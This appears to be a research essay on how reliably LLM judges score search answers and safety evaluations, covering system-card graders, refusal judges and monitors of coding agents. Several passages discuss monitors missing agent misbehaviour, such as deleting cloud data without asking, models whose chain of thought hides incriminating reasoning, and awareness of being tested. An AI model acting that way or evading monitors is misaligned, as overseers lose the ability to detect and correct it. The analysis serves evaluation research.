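All these corrections need a single right label for each item. But for some sentences, such as the one saying that the climb takes "about a week", a careful reader could defend either label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases, which they later called rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They consider careless errors, real differences in interpretation, and the effect of making people pick one label when they think more than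 one is reasonable.

Making people label every sentence as supported or unsupported can make the worse automated judge look better. Suppose that out of 100 sentences, 60 are clearly supported, 10 are clearly unsupported and 30 are debatable, and that people label all the debatable ones as supported. Judge A does the same but misses 5 of the clearly unsupported sentences, so it agrees with people on 95 sentences. Judge B catches all 10 unsupported sentences but also flags 20 of the debatable ones, so it agrees on only 80. Judge A gets the higher agreement score even though 5 of its verdicts are clearly wrong and all of judge B's are defensible.

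Correcting judge B's rate with these labels would lower it from 30% to 10%. The corrected rate is right only if debatable sentences should count as supported, and nobody has decided whether they should.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. In the example, they would select both labels for the 30 debatable sentences. The developer could then report that 10% of sentences are clearly unsupported, and that up to 40% are unsupported if the debatable ones are included. Alternatively, the developer could set a rule in advance, such as flagging a sentence if at least half of the raters include "unsupported" among their labels. A "maybe" option serves the same purpose if the developer instructs raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable.

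In an experiment where five commercial LLMs judged whether comments were toxic, the judge with the best agreement on forced choices performed 34% worse than the one this method selected. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs and reports losses of up to 31%. These losses are measured against labels that allow several answers, so they matter most to developers who accept that more than one answer can be right.

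### Rubrics that people write

People can decide in advance what an automated judge should look for, rather than correct its verdicts afterwards. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes an example from DRAGUN, a TREC 2025 task in which systems help readers decide whether to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, three assessors separately used the open web to research the publisher, the author and the main claims. One of them then merged their notes into a rubric of up to ten questions with short answers. For an article in *The Verge* about Epic Games suing Apple, one question was what *The Verge* is. Essential questions counted for four points, useful ones for two and background ones for one.

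The systems wrote 250-word reports, and the assessors checked which of the rubric's answers each report contained. GPT-OSS 120B then did the same check, using the rubric and two reports that the assessor had already labelled as examples. Its ranking of 26 runs had a tau of 0.872 with the assessors' ranking, so the two rankings ordered about 6% of pairs differently.

GPT-OSS gave the same label as the assessor for 86.7% of individual answers, but labelling every answer as missing from the report would have matched the assessors 86.4% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50.

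In DRAGUN's other task, systems proposed ten questions that a careful reader should ask about the article, and the judge compared them with the rubric's questions. Tau was lower, at 0.678 over 33 runs, which means the judge and the assessors ordered 16% of pairs of runs differently. Kappa was 0.472. Incomplete human labels may partly explain the lower tau. For each rubric question, two other models selected the one or two closest questions from each run. The assessors looked only at those, and the rest counted as different. GPT-OSS compared all the questions, so it could give credit for matches that no assessor had seen.

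The assessors wrote the rubrics without seeing any system's output, so a rubric can include important facts that every system missed. But some of those facts may not be in the collection the systems had to search. The rubrics also don't cover grounding, because the judge checks whether a report contains an answer, not whether the cited passage supports it. And developers could build future systems around the rubrics, which the organisers have published. Dietz and colleagues' system gained much of its inflated score that way.

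### Lists of facts that people edit

In TREC's 2025 RAG track, assessors edited LLM-generated lists of required facts instead of writing them from scratch. Several LLMs extracted facts from the relevant passages, and GPT-4.1 merged them. Assessors then rewrote unclear facts, split complicated ones and changed which ones counted as essential. An answer's score is the share of essential facts that it fully covers.

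Upadhyay and colleagues scored the same answers with different amounts of human work. The table covers the 18 of 20 runs with the highest fully manual scores. The averages and reversed pairs are calculated from the published scores, which have only two decimal places.

| Relevance labels | List of facts | Who checked the answers | Average score | Pairs in a different order from the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
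| Assessors | LLMs, edited by assessors | Assessors | 0.27 | – |
| Assessors | LLMs, edited by assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 14 of 153 |
| Assessors | LLMs | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 18 of 153 |
| LLMs | LLMs | GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 15 of 153 |

Upadhyay and colleagues report that automatic scores for essential facts agreed best with fully manual scores when assessors had edited the lists of facts. That comparison favours the edited lists, because the manual scores use them too. Even so, editing made little difference to the ranking of these 18 runs, and all three automatic versions reversed about one pair of runs in ten relative to the manual ranking.

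Editing the lists also didn't make GPT-4.1 stricter when it checked the answers. With identical lists, it credited systems with 36% of the essential facts on average, while the assessors credited them with 27%. A developer who wants an accurate score therefore still needs people to check a sample of the answers, and could then use that sample to correct the automated score with prediction-powered inference.

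### Asking people to compare answers

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, using online workers and 65 questions from TREC's 2024 RAG track. Each question had six answers, three by people and three by GPT-4o. Five workers compared each pair of answers on seven qualities, such as how broadly they covered the topic and how easy they were to follow.

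Agreement among workers who compared answers was low at first, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Removing roughly the least reliable quarter of the workers raised it to 0.41. When a smaller group graded 47 answers one at a time, alpha was only 0.21 after the same filtering. Some of the improvement from filtering is automatic, because a worker's reliability score depends on agreement with the others. But both methods were filtered the same way, so the advantage of comparisons is probably real.

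Five workers' votes on one quality of one pair of answers cost about $0.30. GPT-4o did the same task for less than half a cent per judgment, but its alpha with the workers' combined labels was at most 0.16 on any quality. Its own judgments before and after the answers were reordered agreed much more closely, with an alpha of up to 0.90. GPT-4o may have agreed so little with the workers partly because it lacked the rubric and labelled examples that the DRAGUN judge had, though the two tasks are too different to be sure.

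Human comparisons can also correct an LLM judge's win rate, since a win rate is a proportion. Lee and colleagues made such corrections on Chatbot Arena. But comparisons can't show how many sentences in either answer are unsupported. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual accuracy and consistency with the sources because workers would have had to compare each answer closely with its sources. Correcting a hallucination rate still requires people to do that for at least a random sample of answers.

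## What follows for safety evaluations?

Safety evaluations also depend on LLM judges, which developers use to count false statements in a chatbot's answers, decide whether a model refused a harmful request, and look for misbehaviour in the records of AI agents. The research on search engines mostly shows that judges can rank many systems by their average scores. Safety decisions more often depend on an absolute rate, a rare event or a small gap between two strong models, and a stable ranking is little evidence that a judge can measure these accurately.

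### Graders in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows what the card discloses about the graders used for five of its measures.

| What the grader decides | Grader named | Agreement with people stated |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer contains a factual error | No | No |
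| Whether a response breaks OpenAI's safety policies | No | No |
| Whether a coding agent misbehaved, and how badly | No ("our monitor") | No |
| Which of two agent sessions is real and which is simulated | GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Whether a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | GPT-5.4 Thinking | No |

The hallucination test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. Here a hallucination is any false statement, even if a source supports it. The card reports how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. The second figure is probably more reliable, because a grader that is told which error to look for has an easier task. The first figure uses the all-or-nothing rule, so longer answers have more chances to fail.

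OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It also says its graders change over time and that readers generally shouldn't compare safety scores across system cards.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a judge used in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the model's awareness of being tested shaped what it did. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This share depends heavily on how strict the judge is near the cut-off. If another 10% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts had scored 5, a judge that scored everything one point higher would report 53% for the same behaviour.

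### What carries over from search evaluation

Voorhees and later researchers found that replacing the assessors changed many labels but hardly changed the ranking of systems. A safety team that wants to discard the worst of twenty models is in much the same position as the organisers of TREC, because the team compares average scores over many prompts and most of the gaps are large.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from each of four models. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses it flags, is 3% for two models and 6% for the other two. This could happen if some models repeat the harmful request while refusing it, and the judge sometimes mistakes that for help.

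| Model | True fault rate | False-alarm rate | Reported fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 4.7% |
| B | 2% | 6% | 7.7% |
| C | 10% | 3% | 11.7% |
| D | 20% | 6% | 22.8% |

For model A, the judge flags 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of responses correctly and 0.98 × 0.03 = 2.9% by mistake. For model B, mistaken flags rise to 0.98 × 0.06 = 5.9% of responses. The judge still ranks C and D correctly, and would even if their false-alarm rates were swapped.

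A and B are equally safe, but the judge reports a much higher rate for B. A developer with a 5% limit would release A and hold back B. As in the earlier search engine example, testing more responses would only make the mistake more convincing. The correction formula would give 2% for both models, but only if people had measured the judge's error rates on each model separately.

The reported rates are also more than twice the true rates for both models. This error matters to someone deciding whether a model is safe enough for children, though a search engineer could ignore it, because nobody needs to know a search engine's true nDCG.

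### Rare events

A small error rate matters more when the fault is rare. To forecast how Astra would behave, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn. A monitor graded each result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at grade 3 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%), and it flagged neither at grade 4.

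A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from only 39 tasks. A monitor false-alarm rate just 0.07 percentage points higher for Sol than for Astra would be enough to explain the difference. Few studies of LLM judges could detect such a small gap in error rates, since most use a few hundred to a few thousand human labels.

The monitor may also have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Suppose both models misbehaved in 81 tasks and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases, which gives 73. To get 34 for Astra, the monitor would have had to catch only 42% of its cases. A drop that large seems unlikely, especially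 if the monitor also saw what the models did, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

When real cases are very rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as the monitor's highest grade shows. Grade 4 is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, every grade 4 the monitor has given outside synthetic tests has been a false alarm.

Some safety judgments don't depend on average scores. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A handful of such incidents would barely change an average over thousands of graded transcripts.

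### Small gaps between strong models

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, grades answers against written criteria. Long answers have more chances to meet these criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers.

| Model | Raw score | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 |
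| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 55.8 |

The adjustment is reasonable, but it moves Astra from third place to first. The adjusted scores differ by at most 2.5 points, while Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference alone could change HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. OpenAI says HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling and recommends a newer version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. Astra leads on that version with or without the adjustment.

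Hallucination rates can be even closer together. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5. An AI model with web access graded the claims. If these figures are right, the grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.8% of GPT-5.2's correct claims, which would make it far more accurate than any grounding judge described earlier. This is possible, since most claims in ordinary conversations may be easy to check. But if the rate at which the grader wrongly flagged correct claims was 0.3 percentage points higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-5.2, there might be no real improvement.

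### Tests of safety judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that tests a judge on altered responses. One test rewrites a response so that the correct verdict is reversed. Other tests change only its wording, length or layout, so the verdict should stay the same.

The test closest to monitoring an agent used transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The transcripts were edited so that 16 violated the grading criteria and 16 satisfied them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

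| Judge | Violations missed | Sound transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Gemini and Claude were both 81% accurate overall, but if an agent broke the rules in 20% of its tasks, Claude's verdicts would give a rate of about 19% and Gemini's about 38%. Claude's figure is nearly right only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. A panel of three judges did no better than GPT-4o or Llama alone.

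With 16 transcripts of each kind, these error rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude's miss rate runs from about 11% to 59%, so the test can't establish which judge is best. It does show that judges can miss violations that people have confirmed.

Dev and colleagues also tested judges on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Opus. The judges' average scores ranged from 60% to 79%, though Dev and colleagues call them robust on both sets. When responses had been altered to reverse the correct verdict, the judges gave the expected verdict 63% of the time on HarmBench and 50% on FORTRESS, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no verdict. Some of these failures may come from the test itself, because GPT-4o mini wrote the altered responses and may not always have turned a safe response into a clearly harmful one.

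On HarmBench, the judges scored 50% to 62% when only the spacing of the text had changed. They scored 68% on exact copies, so spacing explains only part of the problem. If judges react to layout, a model could look more or less safe because of how it formats its answers.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges on 534 items and reached a more favourable conclusion. The tasks included detecting harmful advice, personal information, malicious code and successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Several open models with 32 billion or more parameters also came close to the human labels.

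These labels came from a single annotator, and only 34 of the items were jailbreaks. The datasets also had similar numbers of harmful and harmless items, which makes a high F1 score much easier to reach. Suppose a judge catches 96% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. If half the responses are harmful, its F1 score is 0.96. If only 2% are harmful, the same judge correctly flags about 19 out of 1,000 responses and wrongly flags about 39, so its F1 score falls to 0.49.

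### When people find the verdict difficult

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. Each scenario had four improper requests, from openly improper to well disguised, and one legitimate request. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused. Three people then judged about 1,000 of the same responses.

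| Request | Refusal rate reported | People unanimous | GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79% | 80% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Overt | 56% | 93% | 93% | 0.86 |
| Covert | 45% | 77% | 78% | 0.55 |
| Most covert | 28% | 94% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Legitimate | – | 98% | 99% | 0.87 |

Agreement is lowest for the "most overt" and "covert" requests, so it doesn't fall steadily as requests become better disguised. These two kinds often ask whether something is acceptable or how to do it. The other two kinds of improper request ask the model to produce something, such as a row of a results table. It is easy to see whether a model has written the row, but harder to say whether a mixture of warnings and advice counts as help. People also found these cases difficult.

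The study's main finding, that models failed to refuse 72% of the most covert requests, is therefore fairly secure. The 45% refusal rate for covert requests isn't, because it would be off by about 22 percentage points if all of GPT-5.5's disagreements with people went in the same direction. If they went equally in both directions, the rate would be about right. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which is the case.

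The overall kappa of 0.857 barely reflects this problem. It is higher than the 0.76 average of the five kappas in the table, partly because the judge uses different labels for legitimate and improper requests. Separate labels prevent it from confusing the two groups and lower the agreement expected by chance. With only two labels, refused or not refused, the overall kappa would be about 0.81.

Meguimtsop and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge the responses. On covert requests, it agreed 92% of the time with GPT-5.5 but only 77% of the time with the human majority. Changing the judge would therefore have made little difference to the results, and a developer who took that consistency as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong about the covert requests.

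Safety judges may also fail to return a verdict, a problem that relevance judges seldom face. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable verdict on 4.5% of all responses and 7% of those to the most covert requests. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content, and they had to exclude three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the test material. If a developer drops such cases, the reported rate may leave out some of the most harmful responses.

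People can also disagree about safety for reasons that better instructions won't remove. To study these differences, Lora Aroyo and colleagues created the DICES dataset in 2023, in which a large, deliberately diverse group rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. If most raters consider a conversation harmless but many in one group find it unsafe, a single majority label would hide that disagreement. As with debatable grounding, a developer has to decide whose objections count before anyone can say whether the judge made a mistake.

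### Judges screen, people review

Developers are partly right if they reply that the judge only flags suspicious cases and people decide what they mean. OpenAI's internal monitoring works roughly like this, alerting staff who can stop a job. The table applies this process to 10,000 responses each from models A and B of the earlier example and from a new model, E. All three have a true fault rate of 2%, or 200 harmful responses each, but the judge catches only 60% of E's.

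| | Model A | Model B | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 474 | 768 | 414 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 180 | 180 | 120 |
| Missed by the judge | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Fault rate after review | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Reviewing the flagged cases removes the false alarms, so B no longer looks worse than A. But reviewers never see the harmful responses that the judge missed, and E now looks a third safer than the others. The more of a model's harmful responses the judge misses, the safer the model will look. Developers who train models against a similar judge could unintentionally produce a model whose harmful responses this judge tends to miss.

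The table also assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, adjudicators accepted as real nearly every error that a model quoted to them, so reviewers who see the judge's argument may confirm some false alarms. A second LLM is not a good substitute for these reviewers. When Biskupski and Kleber had a model check its own first verdict and correct any mistakes, nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse.

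In OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol, people could easily read all 107 cases at grade 3 and count the false alarms. Finding the missed cases would take much more work. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a grade 3 flag and found no serious misbehaviour, the true rate among such tasks could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 160 missed cases for Astra, compared with 34 flagged. To show that Astra probably had no more missed cases than flagged ones, they would have to read nearly 4,800 such tasks and find no serious misbehaviour.

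Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the tasks where a miss is most likely. The monitor graded about 7,400 of Astra's tasks 1 or 2, and any serious cases it underrated are probably among them. Reviewers should still read some tasks graded 0, because a judge can also miss a violation completely.

Another option is to plant known violations among the transcripts and count how many the judge finds, as Dev and colleagues did. This measures sensitivity directly, even if real violations are too rare to collect. But the planted cases have to resemble real ones, and making them takes human work. People had to edit 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts in which an LLM had tried to plant a violation.
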